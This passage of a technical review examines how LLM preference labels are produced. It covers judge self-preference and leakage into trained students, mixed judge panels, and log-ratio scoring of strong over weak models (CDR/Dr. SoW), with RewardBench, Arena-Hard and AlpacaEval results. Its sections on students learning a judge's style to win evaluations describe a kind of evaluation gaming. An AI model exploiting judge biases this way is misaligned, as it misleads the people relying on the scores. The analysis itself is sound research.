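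Training a student on a model's labels produces much less of this favour than training it on the model's answers. In another experiment, the student first learned from human-written examples and then wrote two answers to each prompt, and the large models only labelled the pairs for DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for training on the models' answers. For evenly matched students, these scores correspond to win rates of about 53% and 62%. The lower score is consistent with how little information a preference label contains, but this is a single comparison and doesn't cover pairs in which the judge wrote one of the answers.

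### One model in every role

Those mixed pairs are common in practice. The Tencent team's candidates, for example, included answers from ChatGPT, and GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled them. Self-preference can then bias the labels directly, because the judge marks its own answers as chosen more often than their quality warrants. If the same model also evaluates the student, it will reward the features the student learned from its labels.

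Tsai and colleagues reported a gain of 13.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B when GPT-4o wrote the examples, labelled the data, served as the opponent and acted as the final judge. The gain fell to 8.4 points when Llama 3.1 70B labelled the data instead and GPT-4o remained the final judge. Part of the 5.2-point difference may come from worse labels, and part from GPT-4o's bias towards a student trained on its own labels. Tsai and colleagues say they cannot separate the two effects, and they had no human comparisons to help them do so.

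Even the 8.4-point gain could include some favour, if GPT-4o prefers its own style. An untrained student would then start at a disadvantage against GPT-4o, and learning that style would remove the disadvantage without making the answers more useful. GPT-4o tends to underrate itself on Arena-Hard, however, so the effect could be small here or even reversed. The reported gain is therefore an unreliable estimate of how much people would prefer the trained student, and the size of the error is unknown.

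### Other families and mixed panels

The obvious precaution is to choose a judge from a model family that wrote none of the candidates, and an evaluator from a third family. This removes direct self-preference from the labels and makes leakage less likely, but it doesn't guarantee independent judgements. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, for example, have a near-zero leakage score, so replacing one with the other would hardly have changed the verdict on their students. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the verdict was right.

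A panel of judges from several model families dilutes each judge's bias towards its own family. If three judges' scores are simply averaged, a 9-point bias in one judge adds 3 points to the result, and an opposite bias in another can cancel it. A second judge from the same family would double that contribution to 6 points, so the panel has to be balanced. Awuni and colleagues found that panels in which one judge was related to one of the candidates reached a different result from a balanced panel on 18.5% of pairs. Some of those differences will have been ordinary disagreement over close pairs, since removing one family from the balanced panel changed the result on between 2.2% and 13.4% of pairs.

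Judges make overlapping errors, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent ones would. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli, *Nine judges, two effective votes*. Nine judges would be worth about two independent ones if the errors of any two had a correlation of 0.44, which is not extreme for models with similar training data. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges share.

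Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in UDA, which trains a small network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the panel's consensus. The network compares both answers with the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can detect when the judge favours text like its own. On their prompts, the range of self-ratings narrowed to between −15% and +4%, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. However, the method may strengthen a bias that most of the panel shares.

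Human labels can help choose and weight the judges. Koyama and colleagues fitted a weighted panel of five captioning models to about 26,000 human judgements. The panel's self-preference score was 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. Its agreement with people was about the same on one benchmark and slightly lower on another. The panel needs five model calls per answer, which is practical for evaluating a student model but less attractive for labelling a large dataset.

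People can also compare a sample of the student's answers directly. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 points. A sample of that size is large enough to detect the 12-point distortion that Li and colleagues found when the same model wrote the training answers and judged the student, but too small to detect the distortion of under 3 points that labels alone produced.

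## Scoring answers by the probability ratio of two models

Position bias, length bias and self-preference can all affect a judge's verdict. A developer who can read token probabilities can instead compare the probabilities that two related models assign to each answer. Tao and Li did this when they labelled pairs with the implicit reward of a small annotator, which they had first trained on human labels. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CDR*, extended the idea to almost any two models from the same family. Their full method, customised density ratios, adds domain instructions to the prompt, but the score also works without them.

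### Where the implicit reward comes from

Classic RLHF tries to raise the reward while keeping the student close to a reference model. As a formula, for a prompt x, the student π should maximise the average, over its own answers y, of

r(x,y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model π₀. A larger β increases the penalty for this divergence.

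Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β ) / Z(x).

The best possible student, π*, multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the new probabilities add up to one. Solving the equation for r and substituting the result into the goal gives β · log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term doesn't depend on the student, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so no other student can do better.

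Solving for r gives

r(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it would mean summing over every possible text. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, it appears in both rewards and cancels:

r(x,A) − r(x,B) = β · [ log( π*(A|x) / π₀(A|x) ) − log( π*(B|x) / π₀(B|x) ) ].

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8, the rewards are 2 for A and 1 for B, and β is 1. Multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of its reward gives 1.48 for A and 2.17 for B, so Z is 3.65 and the best student gives A a probability of 0.40 and B 0.60. The log-ratios of student to reference probability are 0.70 for A and −0.30 for B. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z, which is 1.30, so the gap between them is exactly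 1, the same as the gap between the rewards. The ratio ranks A first, even though the trained student still gives B a higher probability because the reference model's probability for B was so much higher.

The result is exact only for a perfectly trained student, which no real training run produces. A deeper limitation is that the algebra works for any two models. If the reward is defined as β times the log-ratio of a strong and a weak model, the strong model is automatically the best student for that reward. The formula therefore always yields a reward, but that reward may have nothing to do with quality. There is reason to expect a link to quality for a DPO model and its reference, since DPO fits their log-ratio to preference labels. Xu and colleagues point out that several other tuning methods don't use a reference model, so DPO's theory gives no such reason for them. Experiments are needed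 to show whether their ratios make good labels.

### The log-ratio score

The score that Xu and colleagues use is

r(x,y) = log p_strong(y|x) − log p_weak(y|x).

The answer with the higher score becomes the chosen answer. The score omits β because multiplying both scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The two models should come from the same family, and the strong one should be better in every respect that matters, such as safety, correctness and relevance. Both models only compute log-probabilities for the finished answers, without generating any text.

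Take two answers of equal length with these log-probabilities:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | −30 | −26 |
| Weak model | −38 | −27 |
| Log-ratio score | 8 | 1 |

The strong model assigns B a higher probability than A, but A scores higher on the ratio. The strong model assigns A about 3,000 times the probability that the weak model does, and B less than three times, so the natural log of the ratio is about 8 for A and 1 for B.

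The subtraction removes whatever makes a text easy or hard for both models to predict, leaving the difference between them. B might consist of stock phrases to which any language model gives a high probability, while A might contain an unusual name that lowers its log-probability by several points under both models. Much of the effect of length also cancels, because every extra token lowers both log-probabilities. B's log-probability is 11 points higher than A's under the weak model but only 4 points higher under the strong one, a shift of 7 points towards A. The label is right if the strong model is better than the weak one in the respect that separates these two answers.

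Judges may favour their own family's text because they assign it high probability. If so, subtraction might also reduce self-preference, because the weak model assigns high probability to much of the same text. The score would still reflect any style that the strong model acquired in its later tuning, and Xu and colleagues did not test for self-preference.

The probability ratio does not guarantee the right choice either. Xu and colleagues compare a correct, a partly correct and a wrong answer to the same question. The strong model's average log-probability is highest for the wrong answer, and the plain ratio is highest for the partly correct one. Only the ratio with added instructions is highest for the correct answer.

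### Contrastive decoding

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) used the same subtraction earlier to generate text. In *Contrastive Decoding*, they searched for continuations whose log-probability under a large "expert" model most exceeded their log-probability under a small "amateur" model. They reasoned that large models' failures, such as repetition, are even more common in small models, so subtracting the small model's log-probability should penalise those failures.

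The reversal in the example above also appears in their measurements on Wikipedia text. Repetitive text had an average log-probability of −0.79 per token, text sampled from the model −2.93 and the original human text −3.20, so probability alone ranks the repetitive text best and the human text worst. The differences between the expert's and amateur's log-probabilities were 0.21, 0.59 and 0.62 respectively, which reverses the order, although the human text scored only 0.03 higher than the sampled text.

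The raw difference can also give nonsense a high score. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the expert gave the absurd token "NetMessage" a probability of about 3 in a billion, but the amateur gave it a far smaller one, so it had the highest difference, 10.6. They therefore allowed only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the expert's most likely token. Without this rule, the output of GPT-2 XL bore almost no resemblance to human text. The log-ratio score has no such rule, but it has less need of one because a labeller scores answers that a model has already written and doesn't search all possible text for the largest difference.

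*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) notes that when the expert is the preference-tuned version of the amateur, the difference between their log-probabilities is the implicit reward up to a scaling factor. Contrastive decoding then searches for answers with a high implicit reward. The study varied how much weight the search gave to the ratio and how much to the tuned model's own probability, using 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models. The answers kept high scores on a separate reward measure as long as at least half the weight was on the ratio, and the scores dropped sharply below that. Answer length hardly changed, so it doesn't explain the drop.

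Li and colleagues also tried different sizes of GPT-2 as the expert and the amateur. Using the same model for both gave repetitive text, making the smaller model the expert gave poor text, and pairing the largest expert with the smallest amateur worked best. But an even cruder amateur, which predicted each word from only the previous two, made the output worse. The amateur has to share the expert's typical failures, because otherwise subtracting its log-probability penalises the wrong text.

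### The 221 pairs

Xu and colleagues ran a similar test for labelling. They collected ten models based on Llama 3 8B and eleven based on Mistral 7B. Each family included the base model, an SFT model and models tuned with methods such as DPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO. The Llama family also included Meta's chat model. They measured how well aligned each model was by its Arena-Hard score, with the base models set to zero. The highest scores were 22.3 for Llama and 16.6 for Mistral. For each pair of models, they compared the gap in Arena-Hard scores with the accuracy of the log-ratio score on RewardBench.

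According to the strong-over-weak hypothesis, the further the strong model is ahead of the weak one, the better the labels. The reported correlation is strong. A base or SFT model is recommended as the weak model, and the best-aligned related model available as the strong one.

Only 100 of the 221 model pairs add evidence. The total is 10² + 11², so it includes each model paired with itself and every other pair in both orders. The 21 self-pairs give every answer a score of zero and can't rank anything. The other 200 are 100 distinct pairs, each counted twice. Swapping the two models changes the sign of every score, so a pair that labels 75% of comparisons correctly will label 25% correctly in reverse.

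These mirrored results strengthen the correlation without adding information. Suppose the gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 20 points, and every pair had an accuracy of 70% with the stronger model in the numerator. Accuracy would then not depend on the size of the gap, but with the reversed pairs included, the correlation between gap and accuracy would still be 0.87. The mirroring also partly explains why accuracy is close to 50% when the gap is near zero.

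A fair test would use only the 100 pairs with the stronger model in the numerator and check whether accuracy still rises with the gap between the models. Some results suggest that it does, since nearly every preference-tuned model gave good labels when paired with a base or SFT model. Others suggest that putting the stronger model in the numerator matters more than the size of the gap. The Mistral model tuned with R-DPO, the length-penalised variant of DPO, scored 9.9 on Arena-Hard. It worked well with the IPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF models in the denominator, which scored between 6.9 and 7.5, so a lead of three points or less was apparently enough. Its accuracy dropped noticeably with stronger models in the denominator.

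Gaps this small are also hard to measure. *Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the revised version of the paper, lists the same Mistral SFT model with an Arena-Hard score of 6.2 in one table and 1.3 in another. This 4.9-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between the tuned Mistral models.

Meta's chat model is an exception to this pattern. It had the highest Arena-Hard score in the Llama family, but its ratios were less accurate than expected from that score. Xu and colleagues suggest that the score comes from more intensive SFT rather than better alignment with human preferences. If they are right, a model can gain on Arena-Hard without becoming a better numerator, so developers can't use the gap in Arena-Hard scores to choose a pair.

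### Base model or predecessor

The hypothesis came from an experiment with model families that each had five checkpoints: the base model, the SFT model and the models from three rounds of DPO. Each DPO round used the previous checkpoint as the reference model. The Llama checkpoints scored 0, 3.1, 15.9, 35.9 and 41.2 on Arena-Hard.

The natural model to pair with each checkpoint, according to DPO's theory, is its immediate predecessor. Xu and colleagues found that pairing with the base model consistently worked better, and concluded that DPO's implicit reward is a suboptimal special case of the log-ratio score.

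The result is less surprising given that log-ratios add up along a chain of models. The score of the last checkpoint over the base model is the sum of the scores for every training stage in between, while the score of the last checkpoint over its predecessor captures only what the final round changed, which for Llama was worth 5.3 of the 41.2 points. Under DPO's theory, the latter ratio recovers the preferences behind the final round's labels, but this doesn't imply that scoring by those preferences alone will do well on a broad benchmark.

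The labels for the later rounds make this even less likely. Xu and colleagues say that an external reward function supplies the labels in this kind of training, but they took the later checkpoints from a project that they say used the implicit reward to bootstrap the model. If so, the model was largely learning from its own earlier preferences and had little new to learn in the final round.

In the model family behind the paper's main results, the base model is the worse choice to pair with the strong model. The strong model is Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO, which its developers tuned with DPO from the SFT model OpenHermes-2.5, itself built on the base model Mistral 7B. The table gives RewardBench accuracy. The three log-ratio scores at the top use no domain instructions, but the DPO model did receive them when used as a judge.

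| Scoring method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO over SFT | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| DPO over base | 89.9 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| SFT over base | 79.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| Verdicts written by the same DPO model | 53.0 | 49.5 | 48.3 | 52.1 | 50.0 |
| Trained Mistral 7B reward model | 96.6 | 60.5 | 87.0 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
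| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 95.3 | 75.4 | 86.7 | 82.7 | 85.2 |

The average of 71.9 for DPO over base seems to be an error, since its four columns average 72.6. With either average, DPO over SFT scores about five points higher, although the SFT model is presumably much closer to the DPO model than the base model is.

The whole difference comes from safety. On the other three categories together, DPO over base averages 75.8 and DPO over SFT 75.5. The chain of log-ratios shows what probably went wrong:

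log( DPO / base ) = log( DPO / SFT ) + log( SFT / base ).

The last term is the SFT-over-base score, which is barely better than chance on safety, so adding it to a good safety score mostly adds noise. Including it helped on hard chat, where SFT over base did better than DPO over SFT. In the experiment with several DPO rounds, comparing against the base model included useful earlier rounds of preference tuning, whereas here it added only the SFT stage. The size of the gap between the two checkpoints therefore matters less than what the model learned between them.

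The DPO model's result as a judge is the best argument for the method. When Xu and colleagues prompted this model for verdicts, it did no better than chance, but subtracting the SFT model's log-probabilities from its own gave 77.2% accuracy. This gives a developer with only small open models a usable labeller. It is still three points less accurate than a reward model of the same size and eight points less accurate than GPT-4 Turbo, which is now an old model. Domain instructions close part of the gap.

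### Whose preferences the ratio contains

The method in *Dr. SoW* needs no new labels, and the developer trains no reward model, but it still depends on the preference pairs that someone labelled to train the DPO model. That model's log-ratio over the SFT model estimates what those labels rewarded. The abstract's claim that the method "eliminates the reliance for human annotation" therefore holds only for new labels.

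It is unclear who produced them in this case. The model card, *Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B DPO*, by Teknium, theemozilla and colleagues, describes the SFT data as a million mostly synthetic instructions and chats "of GPT-4 quality or better", but names no preference dataset for the DPO stage. RonanMcGovern asked about it in *DPO Dataset Qs* on the model's discussion page, and other users wanted to know too. Xu and colleagues took most of the models in the 221-pair experiment from earlier research and don't say what preference data those models were trained on.

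*Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method and documents the source of its labels better. A small model is tuned with DPO, then a larger one is trained to reproduce the small model's log-ratio. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model's score on Arena-Hard rose from 39.7% to 49.6% when trained this way from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The small model had learned GPT-4's preferences from UltraFeedback. In another experiment, it had learned human preferences from Anthropic's dialogue dataset.

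If GPT-4 labelled the data used to train the strong model, GPT-4's biases can reach the new labels even though no judge produced them. Licence restrictions can carry over in the same way. Xu and colleagues present open models as a way to avoid the restrictions on proprietary judges, but a developer who doesn't know where the strong model's training data came from can't be sure they have avoided them.

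SFT over base is the fairest test of labelling without preference data, because neither model had gone through preference tuning. It scored 67.0 on RewardBench, well above chance, but training on its labels raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's Arena-Hard score only from 22.3% to 23.5%. Labels from DPO over SFT raised it to 34.6%. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore depended on preference labels that someone else had already collected.

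## Customising the ratio with instructions and examples

The plain log-ratio score combines every difference between the strong model and the weak one, whatever the question. If the strong model is politer, more careful with dangerous requests and better at algebra, all three differences affect the score for a solution to an equation. Xu and colleagues try to bring out the relevant difference by describing a good answer in the prompt that both models receive. They called the method customised density ratios (CDR) in the first version of their paper, from November 2024, and renamed it Dr. SoW (density ratio of strong over weak) in the January 2025 revision.

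### From prompt to label

Xu and colleagues begin labelling with a router, the language model Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, which uses a description of the categories to assign each prompt to safety, code and maths, or general chat. They don't customise the ratio for general chat prompts, because the plain ratio did best on ordinary chat.

For the other two categories, a script adds text T(x) to the prompt. It consists of the category's instructions and one worked example, drawn at random from a small pool. The example has a question, a good answer, a bad answer and an explanation of the difference. The real question comes next, followed by the words "Good Assistant:", so that both models assess the answer as an attempt at a good one. The label then comes from the same log-ratio as before, with T(x) in both prompts:

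r(x,y) = log p_strong(y | T(x), x) − log p_weak(y | T(x), x).

Since both models get the same added text, any effect it has on both equally cancels. Write s for the change in an answer's log-probability when T(x) joins the prompt. Then

customised score = plain score + s_strong − s_weak.

Suppose someone asks for help hacking into a friend's computer, and the plain ratio scores a refusal 2 and an answer explaining how to do it 3, so the harmful answer is wrongly preferred. Adding the safety text raises the refusal's log-probability by 6 under the strong model and 4 under the weak one, and lowers the harmful answer's by 5 under the strong model and 3 under the weak one. The refusal now scores 4 and the harmful answer 1, so the refusal is preferred. If the text had changed the weak model's log-probabilities as much as the strong model's, the scores would have stayed the same and the label would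 still be wrong. Customisation therefore depends on the strong model following the instructions better than the weak one does.

The safety instructions contain four rules:

1. Answer clear and constructive questions.
2. Recognise jokes, puns and fiction, and respond playfully.
3. Refuse harmful, illegal or malicious requests politely but firmly.
4. Handle sensitive topics with empathy.

The first two rules discourage excessive refusal, but one of the worked examples for safety favours a stricter refusal. For the same hacking request, the answer labelled good is a one-line refusal. The answer labelled bad also refuses and explains that hacking is illegal, but then offers some cybersecurity resources. Many people would prefer the answer labelled bad, so someone has to choose the standard, as with the written principles in Constitutional AI.

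The other examples mostly favour fuller answers. For the equation 3(x − 2) = 9, the bad answer is "x = 5", which is correct but has no working. For a question about photosynthesis, the bad answer is one short, accurate sentence. A developer worried about length bias might want to write different examples.

### Accuracy on RewardBench

The strong model in these tests is the DPO-tuned Mistral 7B model from the earlier comparison, and the weak one is its SFT predecessor. All scores in the table date from 2024.

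| Customisation | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| Safety text for every pair | 88.3 | 61.8 | 91.0 | 87.7 | 82.5 |
| Code and maths text for every pair | 91.6 | 60.1 | 89.9 | 89.7 | 83.0 |
| Hard-chat text for every pair | 89.1 | 69.7 | 89.1 | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| Router | 93.9 | 56.8 | 91.0 | 88.0 | 82.6 |
| Ideal routing, chat left plain | 92.2 | 60.5 | 91.0 | 89.7 | 83.4 |
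| Ideal routing, with hard-chat text | 89.1 | 69.7 | 91.0 | 89.7 | 84.9 |

Three of the averages are 0.2 or 0.3 points higher than those calculated from their columns, but this doesn't affect the argument. With the router, the method gained more than five points and overtook the trained Mistral 7B reward model (80.4). Ideal routing brought it almost level with GPT-4 Turbo as a judge (85.2). ArmoRM, based on Llama 3 8B, was the best trained reward model in the comparison and scored well above both, at 90.4.

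Ideal routing gives each pair the text for its benchmark category, which a developer with unlabelled prompts can't know. The comparable ceiling for this router is 83.4 rather than 84.9, because the higher figure includes a text for hard chat that the router never uses. Sorting mistakes therefore lower the score by less than a point.

The router doesn't seem to help on this benchmark. Giving every pair the hard-chat text scores 83.5, which is higher than the router's result, and uses one fewer model. Even using the safety text for every pair, including coding problems, scores 82.5.

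The router also lowered the score on hard chat from 60.5 to 56.8. It is supposed to leave chat prompts unchanged, so the drop presumably comes from trick questions that Mixtral misclassified as safety or coding prompts. Misclassification doesn't fully explain the drop, though, because adding either the safety text or the code and maths text to every pair hardly changes the hard-chat score. Chance and the random choice of worked example may also have contributed.

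### What the added text contributes

Xu and colleagues built up the safety text one step at a time to find out which parts mattered, starting from a single generic sentence.

| Text added to the prompt | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| "You are a helpful AI assistant." | 60.8 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 80.1 |
| The sentence and rule 1 | 56.8 | 83.9 | 81.2 | 79.0 |
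| Rules 1–2 | 57.7 | 89.3 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| Rules 1–3 | 60.1 | 90.2 | 82.4 | 81.7 |
| Rules 1–4 | 59.2 | 91.6 | 77.6 | 79.9 |
| Rules 1–5 | 55.9 | 87.8 | 74.9 | 77.0 |
| Rules 1–4 and a worked example | 61.8 | 91.0 | 87.7 | 82.5 |

The generic sentence raised the reasoning score by 14 points, and the dedicated code and maths text, with its instructions and worked example, raised it by 15.9. So a sentence that doesn't mention reasoning produced nearly nine-tenths of the gain. Xu and colleagues call this unexpected and don't explain it. Both models may have been trained on conversations that opened with such a sentence, making their probabilities less reliable without it. If so, the plain ratio's 77.2 partly reflects a badly formatted prompt, and the 80.1 scored with the generic sentence is a fairer baseline. The router beats that baseline by 2.5 points, compared with 5.4 over the plain ratio.

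Four rules raised the safety score about eight points above the score with the generic sentence. The second rule, on jokes and fiction, added the most, while the rule about refusing harmful requests added only 0.9 points. This makes some sense if the plain ratio already detected refusals well but was poor at detecting when they were unnecessary.

But the rules also lowered the reasoning score by ten points, most of which came back when the team added a worked example. A fifth rule, to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, lowered the score in every category and brought the average to 77.0, slightly below the score with no text at all.

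The worked example helps, although its topic often matters little. Xu and colleagues tested 17 examples from three pools (hard chat, safety and reasoning), and all of them gave averages between 81.7 and 83.9. The highest safety score, 91.9, came from a hard-chat example. The ratio scored 86 to 88 on reasoning with safety examples and 86 to 90 with reasoning examples. Only hard chat shows a clear benefit from matching the topic. Three of the six hard-chat examples scored 66 or more on it, while no example from the other pools scored above 64.3. Xu and colleagues warn that such differences could be noise or overfitting to a small benchmark.

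It is also unclear whether the models use the labels "good" and "bad" in the example or just benefit from a longer, more typical prompt. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they use the labels. It put examples of a user's past preferences in the prompt of a reward model with half a billion parameters, then added an instruction to pay attention to which answers the user had preferred. Accuracy on one test set rose only from 53.3% to 54.0%. A 7-billion-parameter model may well do better, but swapping the two labels in the worked example would have been an easy way to check.

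Two failed variants help to show where the signal comes from. The first needs only one model, and subtracts an answer's log-probability without the instructions from its log-probability with them:

r(x,y) = log p(y | T(x)) − log p(y | x).

This is the quantity s from above. With the safety instructions, it scored 82.3 on safety, about the same as the plain ratio of two models, but only 50 to 58 in the other categories. Instructions alone can therefore sort answers by the standard they describe, but scoring well in the other categories requires the difference between the two models.

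The second variant, which Xu and colleagues report only in the first version of their paper, takes the customised ratio and subtracts the ratio that the same answer gets with no prompt. The difference should measure how well the answer fits the question. The best of the more than 20 prompts they tried scored 58 on RewardBench. Taken at face value, this result suggests that much of the ratio's accuracy comes from recognising the kind of text that well-aligned models write, whatever the question. That reading may be too harsh, because chat models are rarely given an answer without a question and their probabilities for one could be erratic.

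### Searching for instructions

Since one extra rule can undo the benefit of the previous four, a developer needs a way to test the wording. Xu and colleagues automated this with a search that starts from a seed prompt and a set of labelled pairs from the target domain. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generates several new guidelines, and a script adds each one to the prompt in turn and measures how often the ratio then ranks the chosen answer higher. The best guideline stays in the prompt if it improves accuracy. The search ends when no new guideline improves accuracy or after a fixed number of rounds.

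The team ran the search on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, and got two long-winded guidelines about hate, violence, stereotypes and respectful dialogue. With a worked example, these guidelines scored 89.8 on safety and 81.8 on average, against 91.0 and 82.5 for the handwritten rules. The comparison is useful because the team had compared versions of the handwritten rules on RewardBench itself and could have tailored them to it. The small gap suggests that any tailoring had little effect. But the search needs pairs with known labels, so the claim that customisation requires no additional data doesn't hold for this part of the method.

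*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to ordinary judges, with a more thorough search. A strong model uses 100 labelled cases per domain to write several procedures for judging. The method keeps the best ones, adds more specific principles and tests them again. It drops the principles if the shorter version works better, which fits the experience with the fifth safety rule. On cases not used in the search, the resulting instructions raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's RewardBench score from 89.7 to 93.8.

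In their results, a set of instructions written without this search cut Qwen3-4B's hard-chat score from 61.4 to 52.1, while the searched version raised it to 70.8. Having Qwen3-8B write a new rubric for every prompt lowered its RewardBench 2 score from 57.0 to 50.6. One tested set of instructions per domain looks like a sensible compromise, and CDR already used roughly that design in 2024.

### How the scores compare in 2026

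An average of 82.6 on RewardBench was respectable for two 7-billion-parameter models in 2024, but it is low now. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 26 million curated pairs. Their best 8-billion-parameter model scored 97.8, and one with only 0.6 billion parameters scored 85.2. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (October 2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was still the best open reward model of its type in its size class, with a score of 97.6. Qwen3-32B, used as a judge, scored 86.8.

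Scores differ more between methods on the harder RewardBench 2. The same Skywork model scored 87.6 and Qwen3-32B scored 73.2, both excluding questions with several right answers. ArmoRM, which led the 2024 comparison, scores 66.5 on the full benchmark. None of these newer tests includes the ratio, so they don't show how well CDR would do with a current pair of models.

The case for using a ratio at all has also weakened. The ratio was impressive in 2024 because the Mistral model was useless as a judge, but small models can now judge. In Yue and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B scored 80.4 on RewardBench with an ordinary judging prompt, and Qwen3-8B scored 82.4. The ratio still has the advantage of scoring each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect the scores. When Nandakishore swapped the order, Qwen3-8B changed its choice on 22% of items.

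### Training a student on the labels

Xu and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on labels from the ratio. The model generated 32 answers for each prompt in UltraFeedback. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer, and the rejected answer was drawn at random from the others after a length filter. This takes 64 scoring passes per prompt, two for each answer. All the scoring methods in the comparison used the same 32 answers.

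The training method was SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. For a chosen answer A and a rejected answer B, its loss is

loss = −log σ( (β/|A|) · log π(A|x) − (β/|B|) · log π(B|x) − γ ).

Dividing by the number of tokens turns each log-probability into an average per token, and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer has to lead. The team set γ to 0.3 times β. With β at 10, averages of −0.5 for the chosen answer and −0.7 for the rejected one are multiplied to give −5 and −7. The chosen answer leads by 2, short of the margin of 3. The loss is then 1.31, so training keeps pushing the two apart.

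The table shows the results, with answer lengths in tokens for Arena-Hard and in characters for AlpacaEval 2.

| Source of the labels | Arena-Hard | Length | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.3 | 596 | 22.9 | 22.6 | 1,899 |
| ArmoRM | 30.6 | 475 | 55.2 | 48.2 | 1,651 |
| DPO over SFT, plain | 34.6 | 571 | 39.9 | 40.1 | 2,008 |
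| DPO over SFT, code and maths text | 30.4 | 545 | 36.0 | 33.1 | 1,853 |
| DPO over SFT, safety text | 39.4 | 777 | 30.0 | 44.7 | 2,850 |
| DPO over SFT, router | 37.4 | 643 | 40.7 | 46.1 | 2,229 |
| SFT over base, plain | 23.5 | 564 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 1,720 |
| SFT over base, router | 30.4 | 607 | 27.5 | 26.7 | 1,888 |

With the router, the student gained 15.1 points on Arena-Hard and 17.8 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The plain ratio, without customisation, produced 12.3 of the 15.1 points. The student's answers in that case were slightly shorter than the starting model's, so length can't explain that part of the gain.

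The remaining 2.8 points are doubtful, because the student's answers were also 13% longer than with the plain ratio. As a rough check, customisation raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 6.0 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 0.8. Arena-Hard scores in this experiment are not corrected for length, and among the four students trained with DPO over SFT, the Arena-Hard ranking exactly matches the ranking by answer length. The student trained with the safety text for every prompt wrote by far the longest answers, and it came first on Arena-Hard but last of the four on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. These results are therefore poor evidence that customised labels are better.

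Whether the ratio beat the trained reward model depends on the benchmark. The router's student won on Arena-Hard, 37.4 to 30.6, with answers about a third longer. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten, both students scored 8.0 and the untrained model scored 8.1. ArmoRM's student won on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, 55.2 to 40.7, and also had the higher raw win rate despite its shorter answers, so ArmoRM seems better overall.

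ArmoRM may also have had an advantage because it shares its Llama 3 base with the student, whereas the ratio came from Mistral models. However, Malik and colleagues found harm from such a mismatch in reinforcement learning, and the harm may be smaller when the labels only pick pairs from a fixed set of answers.

Customisation helped the weaker ratio, SFT over base, the most. With the router, the student scored 30.4 on Arena-Hard and 27.5 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and its answers were almost exactly as long as the starting model's. A few written rules and examples apparently made up for some of the preference data that this pair of models lacked.

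## Where probability-ratio scores go wrong

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary reward models with log-ratio scores built from the same language models and preference pairs. The ordinary, or explicit, reward models have a scoring head, an extra last layer that turns the network's internal representation of a finished answer into one number. The implicit reward models have no such layer and use DPO's implicit reward, a log-ratio, as the score. Both kinds minimise the same Bradley–Terry loss, so they differ only in how they compute the score.

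### Rewording and new subjects

The team started from six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, two Qwen2.5 models and three Llama 3 models. They trained each as both kinds of reward model on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. For some tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated new UltraFeedback answers. Other tests used maths and code instead. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

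| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, new pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| The same, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| The same, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| The same, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH, another maths set | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The explicit models average 66.5 across the three reworded tests, compared with 60.2 for the implicit models. On maths and code, the implicit models score higher, 72.0 to 62.1, mostly because the explicit models score close to chance on RewardBench's maths pairs.

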